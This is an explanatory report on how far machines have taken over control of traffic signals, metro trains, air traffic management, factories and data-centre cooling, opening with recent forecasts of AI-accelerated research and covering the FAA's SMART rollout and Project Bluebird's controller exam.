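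The newest industry forecasts mostly concern AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI still manage the work by setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue.

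METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides outside evidence that AI progress is speeding up. As Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

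In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as weaker evidence that runaway progress will follow. More research labour has sped up progress so far, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it later.

### How recent forecasts have done

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

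| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
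| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects the same number of points each year will guess too low.

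Forecasts could also be too fast, though. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI advancing to superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. That is still a remarkable result for a scenario many readers must have thought extreme.

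Todd's scoring is limited because he chose the forecasts, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue, which are easy to count. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people underestimated AI's abilities, but not its short-term effect on the economy.

### Will capability or institutions set the pace?

This combination is roughly what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would expect. They call AI transformative and think it will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want people to ask how trials could become faster and how regulators should change.

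Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

The case for continued rapid gains rests on trends that have held or steepened while many people expected them to slow. Its supporters can also point out that AI is getting better at open-ended work. In an earlier trial at Epoch, AI failed all of a researcher's tasks, and the researcher predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. The best models now meet about two-thirds of Epoch's requirements on a broader set of tasks. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of improvement, but they give little reason to think that AI can't learn this kind of work.

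Repeating the open-ended tests with each new model would show whether the chasm is growing. The rapid-gains view would look much stronger if, within a year or so, the best models met Epoch's full standard, METR's staff started using tests that AI had designed, and reviewers accepted papers by agents. If horizons on checkable tasks reached months while these results barely changed, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the chasm. Early evidence slightly favours their view. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, though four months at one company is limited evidence.

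Their claim about institutions needs a different test, because it could be true even if the chasm closed. That test should measure how long organisations take to give a machine the authority to do a job once it meets the standard for that job. At Epoch, for example, Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work. But Epoch is a small research group full of people who study AI, and a bad chart does it little harm. If hospitals and banks handed over work within months of a machine meeting their standards, institutions would not be slowing the change much. If they took many years, even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would be of little use in predicting when a machine will be in charge.

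## Which traffic do machines already direct, and why not aircraft?

Software sets traffic lights in cities around the world and drives metro trains on dozens of lines, usually without human approval. In air traffic control, computers warn of possible collisions and help plan the day's flights, but a person still decides what to tell each pilot. All three jobs involve keeping vehicles apart while moving as many as possible, so comparing them helps to show what an organisation needs, besides capable software, before it hands over control.

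### Traffic lights

The lights at a junction need three settings. The cycle length is how long the lights take to complete one sequence. The green time is how much of the cycle each road gets. The offset is the delay between the green at one junction and the green at the next, and it determines whether a group of cars meets a run of green lights or keeps stopping.

Suppose a main road crosses a side road, and a lane on either can release 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green. The busiest lane of the main road carries 900 cars an hour and that of the side road 450, so the two roads need a green light for at least 50% and 25% of the time. Each cycle also wastes about 10 seconds while one queue stops and the other starts moving. In 1958 the British researcher F. V. Webster published a formula for the cycle length that roughly minimises delay:

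C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the wasted time in seconds and Y is the sum of the two shares, so C is 20 / 0.25, or 80 seconds. Subtracting the wasted time leaves 70 seconds of green. Dividing them in proportion to demand gives the main road about 47 seconds and the side road 23.

If the side road's traffic rises by a fifth, to 540 cars an hour, Y becomes 0.8 and the best cycle lengthens by a quarter, to 100 seconds. A plan that engineers drew up from old traffic counts can therefore soon be wrong.

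Offsets are harder to set because they link the timing of one junction to that of the next. If the next junction is 400 metres away and cars travel at 50 km/h, its light should turn green 29 seconds after the light at the first. But cars going the other way leave the second junction at second 29 and reach the first at second 58, about 11 seconds after the light there has turned red. A setting that suits one direction often delays traffic in the other, and a large city has thousands of junctions.

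Older signals follow fixed plans for different times of day, while adaptive systems keep measuring the traffic and changing the settings. In the 1970s, engineers in New South Wales developed one of the most widely used adaptive systems, SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System). Its road sensors measure how fully cars use each green light, and the software adjusts all three settings a little from one cycle to the next. In Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, the computer at each junction sets its own green times without a central plan. It treats approaching groups of cars as jobs to schedule and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming their way.

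The reported gains are large. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the Carnegie Mellon team drove test routes before and after switching Surtrac on, and found that travel times fell by about 25% and waiting by about 40%. SCATS's developers say it cuts travel times by 28% and stops by 25% compared with fixed plans. Google's Green Light models junctions from Google Maps data and suggests new timings to city engineers. Google's early figures are up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions, which implies that most junctions gain less.

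All three sets of figures come from the systems' own developers. Any adaptive system shows its largest gains against a badly tuned plan, so a city that retimes its signals every year would probably gain less. Still, the relevant human baseline is an engineer who can revisit each junction only every few years.

The systems also differ in authority. Green Light only recommends changes and an engineer decides, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. SCATS and Surtrac are at level 7 or above because they change the lights themselves while people in a control room watch for trouble.

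### Driverless trains

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, with an operator on board to work the doors. Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in 1983, and by 2018 fully automated metro lines covered more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the public transport association UITP. Software on these lines sets each train's departure time, speed and minimum distance from the train ahead. People in a control room deal with exceptions such as a jammed door or a sick passenger.

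Metro engineers simplified the surroundings to suit the machine, the route to automation Simon described in 1960. The trains run on their own track, often behind platform doors, and nothing else is supposed to be there. A city street is much messier, but a traffic light only has to control whose turn it is, and drivers still have to look out for children and cyclists.

Stopping is also safe in both settings. A metro train brakes if it loses contact with the control system. Many junctions have a separate device that switches the lights to flashing if it detects conflicting greens. The software that minimises delay can therefore cause a traffic jam, but it can't easily send two streams of cars into each other. A city can let imperfect software run the lights when simpler equipment limits the harm it can do.

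An airliner can't stop in flight. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds. If the ground computers fail, every airborne aircraft keeps moving and burning fuel.

### What a controller does

Controllers who handle aircraft between airports must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) stress in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that safe controlling involves much more than meeting these minimums. British trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

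Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A computer might predict that they will pass seven miles apart and clear the climb. A trainee controller learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. If the radio then fails, or the wind is stronger than forecast, they still can't collide. Because aircraft can't stop in midair, controllers have to give instructions that keep them safe even if something goes wrong afterward.

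The work also involves planning and negotiation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the London Area Control Centre divides its airspace into 32 basic sectors and combines them into 5 to 15 larger ones, depending on the traffic. A tactical controller normally runs each combined sector and talks to the pilots, often with a planning controller in support. Agreements between neighbouring sectors set where, when and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and the tactical controller has to meet them by telling pilots to turn, climb, descend, change speed or fly straight to a given point.

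Controllers do all this with incomplete information. They know the forecast wind but not the exact wind, and they don't know how heavy an aircraft is or how quickly its pilot will start a turn. Two aircraft of the same type can climb at quite different rates. A metro control system has far fewer of these unknowns.

### Warnings, plans and instructions

"AI in air traffic control" can refer to at least three functions, and they carry very different amounts of authority.

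Conflict alerts predict where aircraft are heading and warn the controller when two may come too close. In the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, they automate the gathering and analysis of information. Such tools are already in everyday use, but they don't suggest what to do about a conflict, as Carvell and colleagues point out.

Flow planners work hours or days ahead, changing departure times or routes to avoid sending more flights into an airport or sector than it can handle. A mistake usually causes delay, and there is time to correct it. Aircraft waiting on the ground can also stay there, so flow planning has the same safe state as a metro.

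Tactical instructions are the orders controllers give aircraft in flight, with minutes or seconds to act. After more than fifty years of research, Carvell and colleagues write, no system in operation makes these decisions for controllers. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that is not yet in operation and uses rules of thumb instead of the latest AI. Carvell and colleagues blame part of the delay on academic researchers, who simplified the problem to suit their methods until it no longer resembled the controllers' job.

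### The FAA's SMART programme

The largest current project is for planning traffic flow. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, chose the start-up Air Space Intelligence to build two connected systems under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), one will be the new core system of its national command centre and will balance demand against capacity. The other, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), predicts congestion and suggests changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

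The FAA argues for SMART by saying that its planners react to bottlenecks they could predict. Weather, airport capacity and other data are in separate systems, so staff switch between several screens and spreadsheets. Airlines plan from different data, and conflicts between their plans may appear only when flights are at the gate or in the air.

Air Space Intelligence had already built a similar tool for airlines. Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, have used it since 2021 to compare suggested routes and choose one. The airline credits the tool with cutting its yearly fuel use by about a million gallons and its flying time by tens of thousands of hours. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a million gallons would fuel an airliner for a few thousand hours at most, but they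 may cover different periods. The dispatchers were sceptical at first but quickly accepted the tool once they saw results. Alaska's experience is encouraging, though planning one airline's routes is a much smaller problem than managing the whole American airspace.

SMART began work around Washington's three main airports on 21 September, and on 10 November the FAA extended it to all 22 centres that control en route traffic. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them. Several people therefore handle the software's output before it can affect any aircraft, and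 controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated, as the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet confirms.

The FAA said that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help by the time of the expansion, and that the average one was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel as a result. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying saved in total. This is thin evidence for a national system, though it may be a reasonable start for a new tool in one region. The savings also depend on the FAA's estimate of how long the flights would have taken on their original routes, which nobody can observe.

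The speed of the expansion is harder to defend. In a 9 October letter published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that they understood the Washington rollout to be the start of a 90-day evaluation, with broader deployment to follow. An evaluation of that length starting on 21 September would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART nationwide on day 50. The lawmakers had asked the agency to pause SMART and disclose what tests it had done, how it had trained staff and what results would count as success. They had heard that some safety workers learned of the rollout only days ahead, or not at all.

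They also asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their local managers had accepted it. This is a good question even for a planning tool, because a controller whose managers have accepted a traffic plan may have less freedom in practice than the FAA's description suggests.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they still had no substantive proof that the FAA had validated the system. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. But Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had relieved some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

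Three days after SMART launched nationally, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the system doesn't feed information directly into air traffic control. If that is correct, this separation limits both what SMART can do and the damage it can cause, much like the device that checks traffic signals for conflicting greens.

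Another complication is that the FAA could gain a financial interest in a product whose safety it has to judge. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor*, reports that the agency was negotiating a possible equity stake in Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes it.

### Will controllers be replaced, and are there enough of them?

US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace air traffic controllers and manage the airspace, Quartz reports. Duffy was asking Congress for another $6 billion to $10 billion to bring AI into the system, for tools that would flag scheduling conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving flights by a few minutes. Nick Daniels, head of the controllers' union, also said the upgrades were not competition for its members.

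The promise doesn't bind the next minister, and it doesn't specify how many controllers the FAA will hire. But it fits what the FAA has bought, since flow planning doesn't remove the need for somebody to talk to the pilots.

There are currently too few air traffic controllers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2025 that the FAA had about 6% fewer controllers than ten years earlier, while flights had increased by about 10%. That is roughly 17% more flights per controller. In Britain, too, the number of controllers may not keep up with traffic. Karp and Iannotta report that NATS, the company that controls most British airspace, handles up to 8,000 aircraft a day and expects jet travel to grow by 2% a year, which compounds to 22% in a decade.

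A staff shortage gives an organisation a strong reason to automate, but it also makes the change riskier. Overworked staff have little time to learn a new system, and the lawmakers' letter cites research showing that overwork makes people more likely to rely on a machine's advice. SMART could reduce the load by smoothing out peaks in traffic, but it can't fill empty positions. That may be why critics told NPR that it won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

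AI might help more directly by training controllers faster. Trainees practise on simulators while staff play the pilots and neighbouring controllers, so the number of role-players limits how many people a college can train. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a simulator in which AI plays these parts and scores the trainee's radio messages for accuracy, brevity and completeness. Such software takes over a teaching job but has no authority over real aircraft, so its mistakes do relatively little harm.

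### Project Bluebird's exam for machines

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has run the best public test of whether a machine could do the tactical job. Its researchers built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace that runs on real flight data, and developed several agents to control the traffic in it. They gave two of the agents a version of the exam that NATS sets its trainees.

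Trainees take this exam at the end of a five-month basic course, the first stage towards a licence. They study weather, law and aircraft performance, and complete about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, an imaginary sector with challenging traffic. Instructors assess them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

Adapting the course for machines took a year of workshops with working controllers and instructors. The team kept the first four subjects and dropped the last two, so the agents sent instructions through software and didn't have to understand pilots over the radio. The team also set the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents had to meet them but not negotiate them. The exam therefore covers the core of the job but is easier than a trainee's in some ways.

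Each agent could practise on the 30 exercises, but the exam scenarios were hidden, as they are for people. The exam had three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched every run, wrote a report and graded each subject as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate assessor then read all the reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each subject. Small isolated errors rarely lead to failure, but a pattern of errors can. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every subject to pass.

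Human judges might disagree with each other or be unfair to machines, so the team tested them too. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour recordings of trainees and agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. A second measure, of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. The researchers also shuffled the scores at random many times and never got values close to these.

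This is moderate agreement. Instructors largely agreed on which runs were better, but a single grade could easily be off, which is a good reason for an assessor to weigh several reports. Instructors were about as consistent in scoring machines as in scoring people, but they could still share a bias, such as a dislike of unfamiliar but safe solutions.

The Hawk agent follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying the training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising height sooner. The Falcon agent instead searches for a good plan. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, generates many variations, keeps the ones that score best for safety and efficiency, and repeats the process.

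Carvell and colleagues report the assessor's verdict on each attempt:

| Attempt | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Both agents failed the first exam. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made reaching the agreed exit level a fixed requirement of every plan. But it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach. The examiners found Hawk's controlling more familiar and gave it higher marks in the individual runs, but not enough to pass. Hawk also missed exit levels three times, once badly enough to involve two other sectors.

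The developers then changed Hawk's rules so that it found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk worked in a consistent way. Hawk passed three subjects out of four, a large improvement in seven months, but still failed the exam because of safety.

Neither agent let any aircraft get too close in its exams, but both failed on safety because they did not always *ensure* separation. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures of this kind, in which the aircraft stayed apart but might not have if a pilot had been slow or the wind had changed. An automatic score that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. The examiners noticed the missing safety margin because they also judged how the agents kept aircraft apart.

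In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird's research at NATS, gave a more reassuring explanation of one agent's failure. The team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. On this account, the agent's design was sound but it lacked processing power.

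That may explain a poor mark for planning, but probably not the whole result. Both agents failed on safety, and Hawk failed on safety again after passing the planning part. Faster computers would let Falcon search more plans, but it would find more robust ones only if the scoring rewarded robustness. Carvell and colleagues see a need for numerical measures of what the examiners look for.

The exam is weak evidence about the limits of AI in general. Hawk, a set of handwritten rules, and Falcon, an optimiser, were both unfinished prototypes, and neither resembles the AI agents that made rapid progress in mathematics and software during 2026. A newer kind of agent might pass, but that would put it level with a trainee who has finished the first course, and NATS doesn't let that trainee direct real aircraft alone.

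### Did the live trial take place?

Bluebird's next milestone was a shadow trial, in which a machine receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out. Karp and Iannotta describe a plan for 2026 to send real-time flight data from the London control centre to an agent. The agent would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so nothing the agent did could reach the control room.

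In an earlier rehearsal with old flight records, the team had an agent control traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above it in the same simulation. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". The digital twin can also copy current traffic with little delay, using a live feed that Pepper and colleagues describe.

As of early December 2026, the partners have published no results from the live trial, and it is unclear whether the trial has taken place. The strongest public evidence about these agents is still the 2025 exam.

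A successful shadow trial could show that the agent copes with real traffic, but not how well it works with the human controllers in neighbouring sectors. In the digital twin, aircraft outside the agent's sector follow their real paths, which those controllers chose without knowing what the agent was doing. If the agent delivers an aircraft to the boundary two minutes early, no neighbouring controller can object or make room for it.

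Bluebird's aims have also become more modest, as its researchers planned from the start. They wanted to see how far an autonomous controller could get, then step back to uses that regulators might accept sooner. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes agents that propose instructions for a controller to judge, and studies how controllers assess Hawk and Falcon's explanations. Falcon's display, for instance, marks the relevant aircraft in colour and draws its plan as a line on the map. The shift from autonomous control to proposals is a move from level 7 or above to about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

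### What happened at Überlingen

Pilots already have to obey a machine over a controller in one situation. The rule followed the collision of a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. All 71 people aboard the two planes died.

A centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller was watching two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had partly disabled the centre's conflict alert and its main telephone lines, so controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe, who saw the danger, couldn't get through.

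About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, known as TCAS, issued their own instructions. These systems exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and the Russian crew received an instruction to climb while the DHL crew received one to descend. The DHL crew complied. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend without knowing about the TCAS instructions, and the two descending aircraft collided.

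The crews could probably have avoided the crash if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and they also criticised the Zurich centre for tolerating a single controller at night. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS order even when it contradicts the controller. Once the pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed.

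The rule gives a machine more authority than a person, but only over a narrow decision. TCAS chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. It has fresher information than a controller, whose radar updates only every few seconds, and it coordinates directly with the other aircraft. Some Airbus models can now fly the manoeuvre automatically. The earlier lack of a clear priority was dangerous, and any future agent that proposes instructions to controllers will need an equally clear rule about whose decision counts.

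### Would more automation prevent accidents?

Supporters of automation can point to tired and overloaded controllers. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, and Quartz reports that investigators found excessive workload had degraded the controllers' performance. Software doesn't get tired, and it can check every pair of aircraft in a sector several times a minute. The Überlingen collision also supports their case, because a working conflict alert would probably have warned the controller earlier, and obeying TCAS would have saved both aircraft.

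Sceptics can also cite this accident. Some of the Zurich centre's equipment was out of service that night, and TCAS, which was working, gave the Russian crew an order that conflicted with the controller's. Each new system can fail, and people can misunderstand it or trust it too much. The lawmakers who wanted to pause SMART worried about this because they believed staff had received so little training.

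Much of the disagreement comes from treating automation as one thing. A better flow plan might have eased the controllers' workload in Washington, but it would not have warned anyone that a helicopter was in the way. TCAS could not have issued an escape command there either, because it issues none close to the ground, where a command to descend could itself cause a crash. A lower-altitude warning system might have helped. The case for automation is strongest where a specific tool addresses a specific kind of accident, and the record of TCAS suggests that such tools can be trusted with real authority.

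There is no accident data for tactical control by an agent, and collisions are so rare that we would learn little about them from a short trial. But the Bluebird exam offers an early measure of risk, and by that measure the agents were not ready.

The benefit of AI may also go to handling more traffic instead of easing controllers' work. The FAA's fact sheet lists new capacity for airlines, cargo and air taxis among the things SMART will deliver, and NATS wants AI to help with growing demand. If an agent makes each controller's work 20% easier and managers respond by sending 20% more traffic, the controller ends up as busy as before. If the agent then fails, one person has to take over more aircraft than they can handle alone, and can't stop the aircraft while waiting for help.

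An experiment could address some of this before anyone gives an agent control. Researchers could give controllers the same difficult scenarios with and without an agent's suggestions, and ask instructors to count the failures to ensure separation. In some runs the agent should make a bad suggestion, and in others it should stop making suggestions halfway through, with traffic at a level managers would schedule. If the controllers made fewer errors with the agent and still coped when it failed, there would be a good case for letting it advise them on live traffic.

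## How much of running a factory has been handed to machines?

Factories suit automation for some of the same reasons metros do. Engineers control what enters the building, and most production lines can stop safely. Machines now do nearly all the physical work in some plants, and they control equipment second by second in most large ones. People still do most of the managing, with a lot of help from software.

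Running a factory has three layers. Physical work means moving, shaping and joining things. Process control keeps temperatures, flows and speeds on target. Management means deciding what to make and in what order, finding the staff and materials, and dealing with breakdowns. In a brewery, a robot stacks the crates, a controller holds the tank at the right temperature, and a manager decides whether to brew more lager before a hot weekend.

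### Who runs a dark factory?

A dark factory runs with nobody on the production floor, so the lights can be off. *Visiting "Dark Factories"* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes two in north-eastern China. At one of them, the steelmaker Ansteel's Guanbaoshan ore-processing plant, robots inspect the equipment and sweep up while two large mills grind ore. Staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

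The other plant belongs to Shenyang Machine Tool. Workers there used to look after one or two machines each and load them by hand, and a supervisor says the automated line has raised efficiency by 50%. The AI that Wu and Hong describe there is used for the fairly modest task of detecting open flames and people smoking, so some people presumably still work in the plant.

The phone maker Xiaomi has gone further with management software. Its plant in the Changping district of Beijing has 11 production lines and makes a phone about every three seconds, according to New Atlas, or roughly 10 million a year if it never stops. Xiaomi's chief executive says that machines do 100% of the "key processes", though that figure depends on which processes count as key. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that the company's own software handles scheduling, inspection,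 internal deliveries and maintenance alerts. The software does part of the management work, but it doesn't choose which phones to make or redesign a part that keeps failing.

Plants like these are not representative of manufacturing in general. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds the convincing results in high-volume, low-variety work, such as a machining cell that makes the same part for weeks. A change in the product mix or a misaligned clamp can stop an automated cell when nobody is nearby to fix it. Workshops with short production runs rarely earn back the cost of the extra sensors and inspection equipment.

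Maintenance is another limit. Many factories have software that models the wear on their machines, but Singh reports that it often only feeds a dashboard and can't act on the equipment. In those cases, someone still has to read the dashboard, so the factory can't run without people.

### Scheduling three jobs on two machines

Scheduling is the part of factory management that suits computers best, and a small example shows why. Suppose a joinery has one saw and one paint booth, and each can handle one job at a time. It has three orders, and every order has to go through the saw before the paint booth:

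- doors need 5 hours of sawing and 2 of painting;
- shelves need 1 hour of sawing and 6 of painting;
- desks need 4 hours of sawing and 4 of painting.

If both machines take the jobs in the same sequence, there are six possible schedules.

| Sequence | Everything finished | Doors finished |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves, desks, doors | Hour 13 | Hour 13 |
| Shelves, doors, desks | Hour 14 | Hour 9 |
| Desks, shelves, doors | Hour 16 | Hour 16 |
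| Desks, doors, shelves | Hour 17 | Hour 11 |
| Doors, shelves, desks | Hour 17 | Hour 7 |
| Doors, desks, shelves | Hour 19 | Hour 7 |

The worst sequence takes nearly 50% longer than the best, with the same machines and the same work. In the worst sequence, the paint booth is idle for five hours until the doors arrive, then idle again until the desks arrive, and still has six hours of shelves to paint after the saw has finished.

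In 1954 the mathematician Selmer Johnson published a rule that finds the best order for running jobs through two machines without checking every order. The scheduler picks the job with the shortest time on the list and puts it in the earliest open slot if that time is for sawing, or the latest open slot if it is for painting. The scheduler then crosses the job off and repeats. Here the shortest time is the shelves' one hour of sawing, so the shelves go first. The next shortest is the doors' two hours of painting, so the doors go last, with the desks in between. No other order can finish sooner, because the painting takes 12 hours in total and can't start until the saw has run for at least one.

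Johnson's rule doesn't extend to most real factories, which have more machines and whose jobs visit them in different orders. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. Three jobs can be done in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sequences, ten in about 3.6 million, and 20 in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion a second would need 77 years to get through that last number. If each of ten machines can take ten jobs in its own sequence, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁵ combinations, although many of them can't be carried out. Researchers published a famous test problem of this size in 1963, and nobody proved which schedule was best until 1989.

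Scheduling software gets around this by ruling out whole groups of schedules at once, or by improving a decent schedule step by step until time runs out. The result may not be perfect, but it is usually better than what a planner could work out on a whiteboard. Software also does much of the arithmetic of purchasing. It works backwards from the delivery date through the parts list and suppliers' delivery times to calculate when to order each part.

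The planner's remaining job is to handle what the software has no information about. If the customer for the doors wants them by hour 8, only the two sequences that start with the doors meet the deadline, and the better of them finishes everything at hour 17, four hours later than the best schedule. A planner who phones the customer might learn that hour 9 would do, which would cut the delay to one hour. The computer can compare all six schedules instantly, but saving those three hours depends on the phone call. An AI agent could perhaps make the call too, if it had the authority to negotiate the delivery date.

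When planners override forecasting software, they sometimes make the forecast worse. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four companies where planners could adjust the software's predictions. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, probably because planners made them when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion. Small adjustments often made the forecasts worse, and so did many upward ones. A company could therefore gain by asking planners for a reason before they change a forecast, and by having them skip small adjustments.

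### From advice to control

Process control was automatic long before anyone used AI for it. The standard tool is the PID controller, which dates from 1922. It compares a reading, such as a tank's temperature, with the target, and calculates a correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Many plants add software that predicts how the process will respond and adjusts the targets. Experienced operators take over when neither the controller nor the software is good enough, for example when a rainstorm suddenly cools the equipment.

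Google's data centres were an early case of AI taking over this kind of work. Their cooling systems resemble a small process plant, with pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators, who checked them and made the changes by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful tricks from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort. They asked whether it could make the changes itself.

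By 2018 the AI system was controlling the data centre's cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the best combination that meets its safety limits. It discards any action it rates as too uncertain. A separate control system at the data centre then checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, which returns the cooling to ordinary rules. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, the system had moved from level 4 to level 7 or above, but it operated within narrower limits than the equipment allowed, which reduced the possible savings.

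At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used before AI control. Nine months later the saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao used a rolling twelve-month average to even out the seasons, but they compared the data centres with their own past performance, so other improvements made in the meantime could explain part of the gain. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13% from a similar approach at two commercial sites, which they tested with the building-controls company Trane. These are still good savings for software, but they suggest that 30% was not typical.

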